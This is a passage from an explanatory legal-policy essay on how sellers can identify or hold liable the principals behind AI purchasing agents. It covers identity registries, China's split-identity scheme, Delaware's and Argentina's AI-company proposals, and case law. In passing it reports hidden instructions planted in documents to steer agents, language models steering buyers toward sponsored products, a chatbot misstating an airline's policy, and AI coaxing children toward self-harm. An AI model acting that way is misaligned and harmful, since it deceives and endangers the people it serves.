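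The registry would also hold a profile of the agent, listing the AI models it runs on, the tests they have undergone and the provider's identity. The profile would name the principal, state what the agent may do and who approved that, and include whatever else suits the trade, such as a short description of the agent's purpose. The agent could let counterparties query parts of the profile.

Each counterparty would decide how much to check. For a $40 order paid by card, the workshop might ignore the identifier. For a somewhat larger order, it might only confirm that the identifier exists, which would show that the registry has linked the agent to someone. Before shipping $100,000 of impellers on credit, it could ask to see the principal's name and refuse the order if the agent did not allow it.

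A neutral third party could hold the sensitive data in escrow and release some or all of it through due process of law if the agent caused harm. Hadfield and colleagues also write that counterparties could trace an agent to a legal person by sending requests to the registry "as necessary". The proposal leaves open whether a request is enough or the workshop must first go to court, and the difference matters a great deal to the workshop.

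Requirements would be stricter for actions that could do more harm. People need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. Similarly, an agent would have to supply more information before opening an account, renting AI chips or synthesising biological material. Before transferring a large sum, it might have to prove its authority or reveal its principal. For the most dangerous acts, the proposal comes close to the view that the principal should always be named.

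Hadfield and colleagues think industry could start with existing technical standards, without a new law or public body. A reader commenting on their article in AI Frontiers objected that registries work only if agents choose to present their credentials. That is a serious problem for the victim of a break-in, who never agreed to deal with the agent, but less serious for the workshop, which can turn away any agent without an identifier. Registration might therefore spread quite well among agents that trade, but hardly at all among agents that attack computers.

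### China's national scheme

The Chinese system gives trading partners no way to look up the principal's name. He and colleagues mainly describe how the system treats individuals, so suppose a dairy farmer wants an AI agent to buy pump parts.

The farmer begins in an app run by the State Information Center, a public institution under China's economic planning agency. The app sends him to the identity service of the Ministry of Public Security, the police ministry, which verifies who he is, partly by checking his face. The ministry tells the State Information Center that he is a real person and sends it a reference number, but not his name. The Center always receives the same number for him, while any other organisation would receive a different one.

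The farmer then installs the State Information Center's connector software on his computer, phone or cloud account. His agent generates a pair of cryptographic keys. The State Information Center registers the public key and issues a credential confirming that the agent belongs to a verified person, without identifying that person. The farmer repeats this step, but not the face check, for each additional agent. The China Internet Network Information Center, which also runs the .cn internet domain, gives the agent an address that looks like an email address.

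If a seller requires proof that a verified person stands behind the agent, the seller receives a new proof when the agent places an order. The seller sees the proof, the agent's address and any details the agent has chosen to share, and keeps the proof as evidence.

To trace an agent, a legal authority first compels the State Information Center to hand over the agent's reference number. It then compels the police ministry to say whose number it is, and only the authority ever knows both which number belongs to the agent and whose number it is.

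| Party | What it holds | What it does not hold |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The farmer's name and his reference number | Any link to his agents |
| State Information Center | The reference number and the agents linked to it | The farmer's name |
| China Internet Network Information Center | The agent's address and public key | The name and the reference number |
| Seller | The agent's address and proof of each order | The name and the reference number |
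| Legal authority, after both steps | The farmer's name and the agent | |

If the principal is a company, such as the manufacturer, a state register of organisations takes the police ministry's place. He and his colleagues care less about that case because a company's identity is largely public anyway. But this case is more common in trade between firms, where the scheme protects the link between the company and the order, which is secret only because nobody has connected the two.

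The split is clearly safer than a single database. The police ministry holds the names and the State Information Center holds the agents, so a thief or corrupt official at either one could not match them from its records alone. But He and colleagues concede that the separation is institutional, not cryptographic. No technical control blocks an improper request, and a government that can compel both agencies can match the records. Neither agency tells the farmer about a trace. Each may log its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the two logs to see how often the authorities have identified someone.

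He and colleagues even state the harshest reading of their design, that it makes the agent economy visible to the government and protects privacy only from businesses. Without refuting it, they reply that the system is defensible only in a country whose institutions credibly restrain the tracing authority, and they decline to judge whether China is one. Their first author runs a company that helped build the platform and owns part of the venture that operates it, which makes these concessions more credible than the praise.

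The scheme also weakens protections that do not depend on tracing. A marketplace that bans a dishonest buyer's agent cannot ban the buyer, who can link a new agent and return without a history. The State Information Center can cut off a person's agents without learning the person's identity, but only on a formal request from an authorised government agency. According to He and colleagues, nobody has yet settled which agencies are authorised or how the person could appeal.

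The workshop also has a more basic problem, because it may not be able to get a trace at all. He and colleagues include breach of contract among the wrongs that tracing is meant to remedy. But they also warn that a power created for serious crime may spread to other uses, and they list civil disputes among those uses. An unpaid bill is a civil dispute. A counterparty cannot make the trace itself, so the register helps an unpaid seller only if the authorities are willing to trace debtors, and in that case the power to identify people is already very broad.

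### Whether the system has launched

He and his colleagues expected a public launch in the third quarter of 2026. They promised to report afterwards, as far as government data rules allow, how much misuse occurred and how often the authorities used the tracing power. By early December, neither a report of a launch nor any of those figures had been found.

In the meantime, Chinese organisations announced several other identity schemes for AI agents. In July, more than 2,000 agents received the first identity codes under a new set of national standards, according to the business news outlet 第一财经's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). In October, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, opened the trial of its own agent identity network to applicants, according to the financial newspaper 证券时报's *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*. The same month, the trade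 site IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026) covered a platform from Alibaba Cloud and the China Internet Network Information Center that builds on existing internet domain names and security certificates and keeps a tamper-resistant log of registrations.

At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 4 November, organisers released a platform for registering agent identities, which is the most likely candidate for a launch under another name. But the science newspaper 科技日报's report from the conference, *智能互联网让智能体既“连得通”又“信得过”* (2026), does not say who runs the platform or whether it splits identities between two agencies.

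Eleven Chinese government departments issued rules in November on digital identities that work across platforms. The state news site 中国网 carries the text in *关于印发《分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定》的通知* (2026). Registration is voluntary, the police ministry verifies individuals, and article 34 encourages using these identities for AI agents.

Registration may not stay voluntary everywhere. Ma (2026) reports in the newsletter *The Agent's Architecture* that the new national standard on identity codes is due to become mandatory later. That standard belongs to a different scheme, but He and colleagues rely on registration being voluntary when they defend their own. They accept that they would have to reassess their scheme if a law made registration compulsory. Even without a law, a farmer whose suppliers all demand the credential has little choice but to register.

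### Dividing the key among several holders

Cryptographers have a stronger way to keep one official from looking up a name. The registry encrypts the name and divides the key among several holders, a set number of whom must cooperate to decrypt it. With five holders and a threshold of three, the key can be pictured as the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis. Each holder gets one other point on the curve. Any three holders can work out the key because three points determine a parabola. Two holders who conspire cannot, because infinitely many parabolas pass through their two points and cross the axis at different heights.

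Suppose each holder has a one-in-ten chance of giving in to an improper demand, independently of the others. A single registry then gives up the name 10 per cent of the time. If two agencies must both give in, the name is released 1 per cent of the time, and if three holders out of five must, about 0.9 per cent of the time. These last two schemes differ more when a court makes a proper demand. If each holder is unavailable a tenth of the time, a trace that needs both agencies fails 19 per cent of the time, while one that needs any three of the five fails about 0.9 per cent of the time.

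These figures depend on the holders being independent. If one government appoints all five and can give them orders, dividing the key gives little protection against that government. He and colleagues make this point but still accept that a divided key resists abuse better than their own design, because an official cannot unlock a name unless enough holders cooperate. They chose not to use one because a country would have to distribute, replace and recover keys on a huge scale, and the police ministry's existing identity service does not work that way. They add that compelling two agencies at least leaves a procedural record at each.

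One could give the shares to bodies that answer to different authorities, such as a court, a privacy regulator, a trade association and a registry abroad. That would protect principals much better against a single government, but it would also slow lawful traces, which hurts anyone with a small claim.

### Abuse and theft of the register

He and his colleagues think the choice of system should depend on whom the principal has more reason to fear. Escrow is attractive if the main danger is platforms and trading partners, because it keeps the principal's name from them. If the state is the greater danger, people should hold their own credentials and decide what to show, even though some will then show nothing. He and his colleagues advise against using escrow at all where courts do not restrain the authorities.

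They also expect the system to fail across borders, because a country with strong courts should not honour a tracing request from a country that lacks them unless the request meets the first country's standards. A seller could then have valid proof that a foreign agent has a verified principal but no way to reach that principal.

Supporters of escrow reply that governments can already compel email companies, banks and AI providers to reveal their customers, so a register changes the state's power less than it seems. This is partly right for a register that only repeats what a provider knows, but less convincing for a system that makes every agent traceable, since much of people's privacy now comes from records being scattered and incomplete. He and his colleagues suggest independent oversight, time limits on the tracing power and published statistics. All three would help, but none yet exists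 in their system.

Theft of the records is a separate worry. Hadfield and colleagues warn that a central registry could expose sensitive facts about agents and their principals, and they propose limiting what it collects and who may use it. But their agent profile adds to the risk, because a thief who copied it would learn who the principal is, what its agent may spend and what it is trying to do. Keeping names and agents in separate places, as in the Chinese scheme, greatly reduces the damage from one theft. However, the records without names still group each person's agents together, so if one agent revealed its owner, a thief who had those records would know who owned the rest.

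### Small debts and decisions about credit

If the bot from the restaurant example abandons fifteen tables, the restaurant might lose $900. No sensible owner would pay a lawyer several thousand dollars to find out who sent the bot. A reseller who knows this can cheat many restaurants out of small amounts without ever being traced, however good the register is.

A registry could handle such cases by agreement rather than through the courts. When registering, the principal would agree that the registry will release its name to a seller whose invoice is, say, sixty days overdue, unless the principal pays, disputes the debt or deposits the money. The August 2026 proposal contains no such rule, but nothing in it prevents one. The registry would have to guard against sellers who invent a debt to learn a name, for instance by charging a refundable fee that they lose if the claim is false. Someone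 would also have to pay for the registry's work in judging claims.

The harder objection is that tracing happens only after the loss. A workshop that knows only that K7 has a verified principal does not know whether K7 pays its bills. In the earlier example, the workshop earned an average of $11,500 per order when it gave every buyer credit, and $15,500 when it could identify bad payers and make them pay in advance. With identity escrow alone, it would still earn $11,500, plus whatever it later recovered in court.

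Tiered disclosure is the best reply, since the workshop can ask for the name before it gives credit and insist on advance payment if the agent refuses. The workshop could also send a registry a list of its customers with overdue bills and ask only whether the buyer is on it. If the list has thirty names, a yes protects the workshop and reveals fairly little about who the buyer is, but it identifies the manufacturer if that is the workshop's only debtor.

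Even if secrecy is optional, fewer buyers may also keep it once sellers can ask for their names. Suppose four fifths of the workshop's reliable customers let it see their names and the bad payers do not. Then 28 of every hundred orders are unnamed, and ten of those come from bad payers. The workshop's average earnings on an unnamed order sold on credit fall to $2,500, so it will sensibly stop giving unnamed buyers credit. Reliable buyers with a good reason for secrecy would then have to pay in advance too, or find a bank or insurer willing to guarantee the payment.

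## The view that someone else can answer for the agent

On this view, a principal may stay hidden from the seller as long as someone who has money and can be taken to court answers for the deal. If a bank has promised to pay a workshop for impellers, the workshop has little reason to care which manufacturer ordered them. If the manufacturer doesn't pay, the bank does, and the bank then has to recover the money. Trade through human agents has long worked this way, because a broker who buys in his own name owes the price himself, and so does a German commission agent. An AI agent cannot owe anything, so another party has to take on the debt.

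### Cards and payment guarantees

Card issuers already answer for buyers at online shops. When an AI agent pays by card, the issuing bank either declines the purchase or takes on the risk that the buyer will not pay. Riedl and Desai therefore expect payment systems to settle most disclosure questions in online shopping. The bank also declines purchases above the credit limit, which limits how much a faulty agent can spend.

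They also count chargebacks as a safeguard. If an agent buys the wrong item or pays an absurd price, the card issuer can often reverse the payment. But a chargeback protects the buyer at the seller's expense, and a guarantee is a good substitute for the buyer's name only if the buyer cannot undo it by blaming its own software. Suppose the manufacturer pays the workshop by card, receives the impellers, and then tells its bank that the agent had no authority to order them. If the bank takes the money back, the workshop has neither the goods nor the payment, and it needs the manufacturer's name to sue.

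Riedl and Desai concede that card payments do not cover some cases, such as promises made before any payment check and restaurant bookings without a deposit. Restaurants could solve their part of the problem by requiring a card deposit. At $60 a table, deposits would have covered the $900 lost on the fifteen abandoned tables, without anyone giving a name. The impeller order is harder to cover because the workshop is selling on credit. The manufacturer would have to ask its bank to guarantee the invoice, and the bank would charge for the risk.

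### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that could answer for an AI agent's deals. Identifiable humans would own it, and AI systems would run it.

A seller who doubts that a clerk speaks for an ordinary company can ring its head office. That does not work with programs that copy themselves and disappear within minutes, so an A-corp would act only through a digital certificate. The owner gives an AI manager a secret cryptographic key to sign whatever it does for the company. The manager can also issue programs tokens with narrower powers, such as comparing suppliers without buying from them, or spending up to $100. A national registry would hold the matching public keys and could also record the limits on each program's authority, so the workshop's software could check an order in a fraction of a second.

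An act would legally be the A-corp's if and only if it had a valid certificate. If an A-corp had limited its purchasing program to $80,000, an order for $100,000 would fail the check. If an order passed, the A-corp could not later claim that the program had exceeded its instructions. This improves on the law of human agents, under which a seller may have to argue about what a principal privately told its agent.

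Arbel and colleagues are less clear about whether the workshop would learn who owns the A-corp. They want founders to disclose the owners, and a change of owner to take effect only once it is on the public record, as with land. Yet they compare the certificate to a credit card, and write that sellers need not ordinarily see the principal's name, although investigators could obtain it. These positions are consistent only if the registry withholds some ownership records from sellers. Otherwise, anyone dealing with an A-corp can look up its owner, and the proposal becomes a version of the view that principals should always be named.

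### Which human, and which AI

Arbel and colleagues think that finding the responsible human, which they call thin identity, solves only part of the problem. The human may be abroad, dead or penniless. Even a careful and solvent owner cannot foresee or watch every decision an AI agent makes, so making the owner pay will often not prevent the next harm. They compare this to a legal system that could punish only Walmart when one of its employees went on a killing spree. The employee could have chosen not to do it, but Walmart may have had no way of knowing what the employee was planning.

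They therefore also want thick identity, which means telling AI agents apart as lasting units, each with its own coherent set of goals. They give the example of twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishment will never change Betty's behaviour. The law would make the same mistake if it penalised one copy of a program for what another copy with different goals had done.

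An A-corp is meant to produce such units without anyone having to look inside the software. AI agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and an A-corp that loses a lawsuit loses some of both. Its AI manager therefore has reason to obey the law and to share control only with programs that have the same goals. Companies whose managers choose badly will have their money wasted and go out of business. Arbel and colleagues stress that this requires AI systems only to pursue goals and adjust to costs, not to have feelings.

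This theory is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Arbel and colleagues offer sceptics an interactive simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties, which is very different from AI systems running companies for years. The theory also depends on the company having something to lose, and Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an owner might take all the money out as dividends and close the company. Thick identity could still help sellers, since an A-corp that had paid 200 invoices on time would have a record worth protecting, and a buyer that started again under a new A-corp would lose it.

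### Limited liability and the unpaid seller

Arbel and colleagues would normally give the owners of an A-corp limited liability, so that they could lose only what they had put into the company. They expect this to encourage people to use A-corps rather than anonymous agents. They point out that courts can already make owners pay personally ("pierce the veil") if the owners use a company for fraud, mix its money with their own or give it too little capital. If experience showed that owners were escaping liability too easily, Arbel and colleagues would accept stricter rules, even unlimited liability.

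Suppose the manufacturer puts $30,000 into an A-corp, which buys the $100,000 of impellers on credit, passes them on to the manufacturer and never pays. The workshop can collect only $30,000. If a human broker with the same $30,000 had bought them for an unnamed client, the workshop could have pursued both the broker and the manufacturer.

The manufacturer would also owe the price if the A-corp had bought the impellers as the manufacturer's agent. But a well-advised manufacturer would have the A-corp buy on its own account and resell, much as TPT Shipping chartered vessels on its own account in *Berge Bulk*. The workshop could then ask a court to pierce the corporate veil, but it would have to pay for the case and might lose. Hadfield and colleagues warn that legal personhood for AI agents could let people escape liability by shifting it to an agent. They doubt that accountability requires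 it, because existing law, including company law, can already hold people responsible for what AI agents do.

### Delaware's draft

A draft law in Delaware, where more than a million businesses are registered, addresses the problem of thinly funded companies. The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated 2 June, would let firms test "artificial intelligence companies" (AICs) for up to two years under state supervision. An AI agent would manage each AIC, and a single owner, called the member, would stand behind the company. During the test, an AIC could trade only with organisations, not consumers.

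Even though the AIC is itself answerable, the draft requires it to give a counterparty the member's name and contact details before dealing with them, and to explain that the law limits the member's liability. The public certificate that creates the AIC also names the member. But a member that takes part in the test must itself be a Delaware entity, which could be a limited liability company (LLC). As Arbel and colleagues note, many states do not require LLCs to disclose their owners. The workshop might learn that "Harbour Purchasing LLC" stands behind the order and never connect that name with the manufacturer that owes the workshop money.

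An AIC must be able to pay its debts as they fall due. Its assets must exceed its liabilities plus a minimum amount of capital, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or similar assets. Under the draft, Delaware's Secretary of State sets the minimum. The member must put in enough money at the start and add more whenever the AIC falls short, and a creditor may enforce this duty.

Suppose the minimum is $20,000, and an AIC has $30,000 left and owes the workshop $100,000. It needs assets of more than $120,000, so the member must add more than $90,000, which would be enough to pay the workshop in full. Read literally, the duty to add capital therefore undoes much of the limited liability that the draft grants elsewhere. Under another section, the member is not liable for the AIC's debts merely for being the member, even "by way of contribution". A court would have to reconcile the two.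 The member would also need to have the money. An applicant must prove that it is adequately capitalised when it applies, but the continuing duty covers only the AIC's capital, so the LLC behind it could have no money left when the debt is due.

The draft also prevents a creditor from suing the member solely because the AIC was the member's agent or instrument, provided the AIC had enough capital when it acted. The member is still liable if it used the AIC to commit fraud or wilfully break the law, or if it knowingly or carelessly let the AIC trade outside its stated purpose. An AIC also may not transfer property to its member if that would leave the AIC short of capital. The manufacturer therefore could not lawfully have its AIC buy the impellers on credit, hand them over for free and leave the bill unpaid.

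The draft presumes that an AIC knows whatever its AI agent knows or can work out, and that the agent intended the foreseeable consequences of its acts. A warning sent to a mailbox that only the AI agent reads would therefore probably count as notice to the AIC. If the agent gave the workshop a false name, the AIC could not easily defend itself by saying that no human knew. This clearly improves on present law, under which it is hard to show that anyone intended a lie that a program made up.

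An AIC may buy insurance but does not have to, and the relevant clause concerns claims against people in their role as members, not unpaid bills.

Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay, the chief executive of Norm Ai, argue in Fortune (2026) that the AIC would make an agent's conduct visible and traceable. They add that the modern corporation was also controversial at first. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* notes that both have an interest in the plan, since Patibanda-Sanchez would run it and Nay's firm is building it. The June text has no sponsor or bill number. Spotlight Delaware reported in mid-2026 that the General Assembly would probably receive the bill in 2027.

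### Argentina's bill

In May 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent Congress a bill on companies run by AI, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. Argentine law currently recognises a company only if people, or organisations represented by people, are behind it, El Cronista explains. The bill would replace the 1972 companies law and add "automated companies", according to Muñoz's (2026) report on a Senate committee hearing in June, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*. Concerns about liability, state oversight and money laundering were raised at the hearing.

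Accounts of the bill conflict on whether a human must own such a company. Hadfield and colleagues liken the company to the A-corp, which humans own, while de Boer, in *Argentina Wants AI Robots to Run Non-Human Corporations*, reports that human shareholders would be optional. This matters to creditors because if an automated company had no owner, a seller could recover money only from the company's own assets and could not use a register to find out who was behind it.

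Culshaw (2026) reports in *Milei busca presentar a Argentina como un “campo de experimentación* that technology analysts have called the plan a leap into the void. It was still a bill on 2 October, when Abel (2026) wrote about it in *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA*. A separate bill, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina's *Ley de Responsabilidad Civil por Daños de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial*, deals with civil liability for damage that AI systems cause. Its stated aims include ensuring that victims are compensated.

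### People who never made a deal

Arbel and colleagues argue that voluntary use of A-corps would not be enough, partly because a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car cannot refuse to deal with a company that has too little money, as a seller can. Some agents will also lie about who they are, and some counterparties prefer not to know. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require AI agents to act through registered A-corps when they deal with the public, and businesses to check the certificates. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm.

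Like an agent ID, the certificate works better for trade than for accidents and crimes. An agent that breaks into a network or publishes a false story has no reason to sign anything, and under the certificate rule an unsigned act does not count as the A-corp's. The victim would have to find the human who built or launched the agent, which is the difficulty the A-corp was supposed to remove. Penalties for unregistered agents would help only if someone could trace those agents.

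Delaware's draft does little for strangers either. Applicants must describe the risks to people who are not counterparties, but the AIC has to make disclosures only to those it deals with. A stranger who knows which AIC harmed them can at least sue it through its registered agent, the local representative that accepts legal papers for a company.

### Insurance and bonds

Compulsory insurance is the usual answer when people can cause more harm than they can pay for. Many countries require it of drivers, so that an injured pedestrian can collect compensation from the insurer even if the driver has no money. A similar rule for AI agents would help strangers who can identify the agent that harmed them. It would help the workshop less, because liability policies generally cover accidents, not a customer's failure to pay.

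A bond fits unpaid bills better. The company behind the agent deposits money, or has a bank or insurer promise it, and creditors can claim on it if the company defaults. But several creditors may need the same money. Suppose the law requires a bond of $50,000, and an A-corp with no other assets orders $100,000 of impellers from the workshop, $60,000 of castings from a foundry and $40,000 of motors from a third supplier. It pays for none of them, so the suppliers are owed $200,000 and the bond covers a quarter of each debt. The workshop receives $25,000, less than a third of the $80,000 it spent making the impellers. It might have been satisfied with the bond when it checked, because it could not see the other two orders.

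A larger bond would reduce the shortfall but also tie up the money of every small firm that uses an agent honestly. A better solution would be to reserve part of the bond for each order, just as a card issuer deducts each purchase from the customer's available credit. The registry would then reject the impeller order, because $100,000 is more than the whole bond, and the workshop could ask for payment in advance.

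The guarantor still has to check who the principal is. In the earlier example, ordinary customers defaulted 5 per cent of the time and the manufacturer 40 per cent. A bank that knew this would have to charge at least $5,000 to guarantee a $100,000 order from an ordinary customer, and $40,000 for the same order from the manufacturer. The manufacturer would probably give up buying on credit, and the workshop would be safe without learning its name. If the bank could not tell its customers apart, and one in ten was like the manufacturer, it would have to charge each of them $8,500, so ordinary customers would pay extra to cover the manufacturer's risk. The guarantor will also want the principal's name so that it can recover what it pays out.

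Money also cannot meet every objection to a hidden principal. The chapel trustees in *Nash v Dix* got their full price and still did not want to sell to a Roman Catholic committee. A bond could pay damages to a politician defamed by 100,000 automated posts, but readers would still not know that a single person was behind them all.

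## Whether the law can find a liable person when the agent is software

A human broker who keeps a client's name secret owes an unpaid seller the price himself, and a court can order him to testify about whom he was buying for. An AI agent owes nothing and cannot testify. Its logs may contain the client's name, but to get them the seller has to know whose computer they are on. The four views first disagree about what should replace the broker's liability and testimony. Since the 1990s, legislators have dealt with the related question of whether a firm can escape liability for an order by saying that its computer placed it.

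### Rules on whose act it was

Under section 14 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), two programs can make a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. According to the official commentary, the necessary intention comes from how people program and use the machines. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was "the act of the person", which includes the actions of that person's software, according to the commentary. The drafters wanted to prevent anyone from attributing an order to a machine instead of to the person operating or programming it.

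In the commentary's example, a computer that monitors stock levels issues a purchase order that includes its owner's name or other identifying information. Where the name is missing, the commentary suggests other evidence, such as the line a fax machine prints across the page, a letterhead, past dealings between the parties, a PIN or a cryptographic key. This evidence helps only if the seller can trace it to a person or firm. A Maryland statute on contracts for software and digital information, which PocketLaw's *Determining attribution* reproduces, expressly puts the burden of proof on the party that relies on the attribution.

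Under the commentary, a contract can be anonymous. A visitor who clicks "I agree" on a website without giving her name can be bound by its terms, and the site's owner can prove she agreed by showing that she could not have got the site's information without clicking. But the contract is of little use if the owner cannot work out whom to sue.

Section 101(h) of the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly protects a contract made by an electronic agent if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The law firm Baker McKenzie takes this to mean that electronic agents can bind a principal, but that courts decide when attribution is appropriate.

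In July 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting for countries to copy. Article 7 first applies any attribution procedure the parties have agreed on. Firms that trade regularly can agree on one in advance, and *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of standard terms for automated contracts between businesses. If the parties have not agreed on a procedure, as when a workshop receives an email from a stranger, article 7 attributes the system's action to the person who used the system for that purpose.

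In its guide to the Model Law, UNCITRAL (2025) describes this as identifying the person "behind" the output. The guide means only that the law should link the output to a person rather than to the system, which doesn't tell an unpaid seller who that person is. Article 7 does not verify who sent a message, decide who is liable or replace agency law. A judge would look for the person with the strongest link to the action, considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited, but could compare only the people the seller had managed to find.

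In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the customer knew whom to sue because the chatbot was on the airline's own website. It told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. A tribunal in British Columbia took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

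The parties in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) also knew each other. In April 2017 a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange led B2C2's trading program to sell ether to other customers at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades. When B2C2 sued, Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers had made a mistake and B2C2 had known about it. No human at B2C2 had been watching the trades, so a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. The judges found that he had not written it to exploit such a mistake, so the trades were valid. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest trader would have concluded on seeing the prices.

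The majority's test suits a program that does exactly what its author wrote, and B2C2's programmer was one of its own directors. The test is hard to apply to a purchasing agent built on a language model, because the engineers who trained the model work for another company and have probably never heard of the buyer. If the workshop had sent a message to the agent's mailbox saying it would give the manufacturer no more credit, a court that asked what the programmer knew would find no knowledge of the warning. UNCITRAL considered a rule on whose state of mind counts, but left the matter to judges.

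California has gone furthest in stopping defendants from blaming software. Since January 2026, a person sued for harm caused by AI that they developed, modified or used may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or show that someone else was at fault. In the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), a supporter of the law pointed to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide. It is uncertain whether an unpaid invoice also counts as a "harm" under this law. The law restricts what a defendant may argue, so it helps only people who have already identified someone to sue.

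### Several people behind one agent

A seller who traces an agent may find that several companies influenced what it did. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) points out that agency law assumes one principal and one agent at each link in a chain. With an AI agent, the model's trainer and host, the agent's developer and the user all shape what it does. Outsiders can also influence the agent by hiding instructions in a document it reads. The paper cites a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents.

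Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, calls the companies that design, build and market AI agents "shadow principals". Their influence over an agent is lasting and extensive but hidden and incomplete, even while the agent supposedly acts for its user. Lee argues that agency law cannot yet deal with these companies properly, but would adapt the law rather than abandon it. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term more broadly to include platforms and advertisers.

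This makes it less clear who would have to be named under a duty to "name the principal". The European Commission's guidelines call for naming the person on whose behalf the agent is acting. For the impeller order, that is most naturally the manufacturer, which asked for the parts and will receive them. The company that trained the model affected how the email was worded, and perhaps which supplier the agent chose, but it bought nothing, and influence over an agent is not enough to make it a debtor.

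| Candidate | What it controls | Would a duty to name the principal cover it? | What the workshop could do with its name |
|---|---|---|---|
| User (the manufacturer) | The request and the budget | Yes | Check its credit and sue for the price |
| Operator (a consultancy) | The agent's settings and accounts | Only if it buys for itself | Get the agent stopped and ask who the client is |
| Provider | The agent's tools and standing instructions | Not normally | Ask a court for its customer records |
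| Model developer | The model's training | Not normally | Very little |

The user usually has the greatest need to know the shadow principals' names. If a platform has told a shopping agent to favour certain sellers, the shopper pays too much, while the seller who gets the order has no complaint. A rule that made the agent give only the shopper's name would not reveal the platform. Lee's argument is therefore a good reason to tell users who influences their agents, but a weaker reason to tell counterparties.

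The word "principal" can mislead. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, describes a hypothetical traveller who tells an airline's own AI agent to book a flight for under $300. The traveller gives the instructions but is the counterparty, because the agent belongs to the airline. A rule that required naming whoever typed the request would name the traveller instead of the airline.

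### An order for $40,000 of custom parts

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing manager has an AI agent order custom pump shafts from a workshop for $40,000, payable thirty days after delivery. A consultancy runs the agent for the manufacturer, and a software company provides it. When the shafts are ready, the workshop receives an email from the address used for the order, saying that the buyer does not recognise it. The shafts fit only one machine and are worth $2,000 as scrap, so the workshop has lost $38,000. It obtains a subpoena for the email account's records and finds that the account is in a false name and was paid for with a prepaid card. The manufacturer has $10,000 left, and the consultancy has $50,000.

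If the agent did not disclose its principal, the workshop still has good legal claims. The manufacturer authorised the purchase, so it owes the money. The consultancy probably owes it too, because as a company it can be an agent in law, even though its software cannot. If it agreed to buy for the manufacturer and used software to do so, the Restatement's usual rule should make it a party to the contract, as it would a human broker who did not disclose his client. Between them they could pay the whole $38,000, but the workshop collects nothing because it cannot identify either one.

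The provider is a poor target for a lawsuit even if the workshop can find it. It has no contract with the workshop, and although the workshop could sue it for negligence, courts are reluctant to award strangers damages for purely financial losses. The California law would stop the provider from blaming the agent's autonomy, but the workshop would still have to prove everything else. The provider's customer records are probably more useful to the workshop than a claim against the provider.

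If the order named the manufacturer, the workshop can sue it at once and collect $10,000. But the consultancy is no longer liable, because it acted for a disclosed principal. Naming the manufacturer helps the workshop most before the work starts, when it could have asked for the money in advance. If the name was false, the firm named will deny the order, and the workshop will have to prove that the order was that firm's act. The workshop may be able to sue the consultancy for claiming an authority it did not have, but it has to find the consultancy first.

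Under escrow, the workshop knew only that a registry had recorded a principal. It now spends $5,000 to get a court to release the manufacturer's name, and can then make the manufacturer say who ran the agent. Because the manufacturer was unidentified when the workshop accepted the order, the consultancy should still be liable under the Restatement. The workshop collects $10,000 from one and $28,000 from the other, leaving $33,000 after the $5,000 expense.

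| | Silence | Full naming | Escrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim against the manufacturer | $38,000, but the workshop cannot find it | $38,000 | $38,000, once a court releases the name |
| Claim against the consultancy | $38,000, but the workshop cannot find it | None | $38,000 |
| Claim against the provider | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| What the workshop keeps | $0 | $10,000 | $33,000 |

The table omits the cost of the lawsuits, and an English court might not hold the consultancy liable for an unidentified client. The comparison also depends heavily on whether another company runs the agent for the principal. If the manufacturer runs the agent itself, there is no second debtor, so the workshop keeps $10,000 under naming and $5,000 under escrow.

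Suppose the manufacturer, once found, says that the agent malfunctioned and that nobody wanted the shafts. Under article 7 of the Model Law, it cannot deny attribution merely because the result was unexpected. Countries may also adopt article 8, which protects a party that could not reasonably have expected its system's action, but only if the other side knew or should have known that the action was unexpected. A workshop that knows the buyer builds twelve machines a year might well question an order for four hundred shafts, but one that does not know who is buying has much less reason to. A principal that hides its name therefore makes this defence harder for itself to use, so disclosure can sometimes protect the buyer as well as the seller.

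### Does the missing defendant make disclosure necessary?

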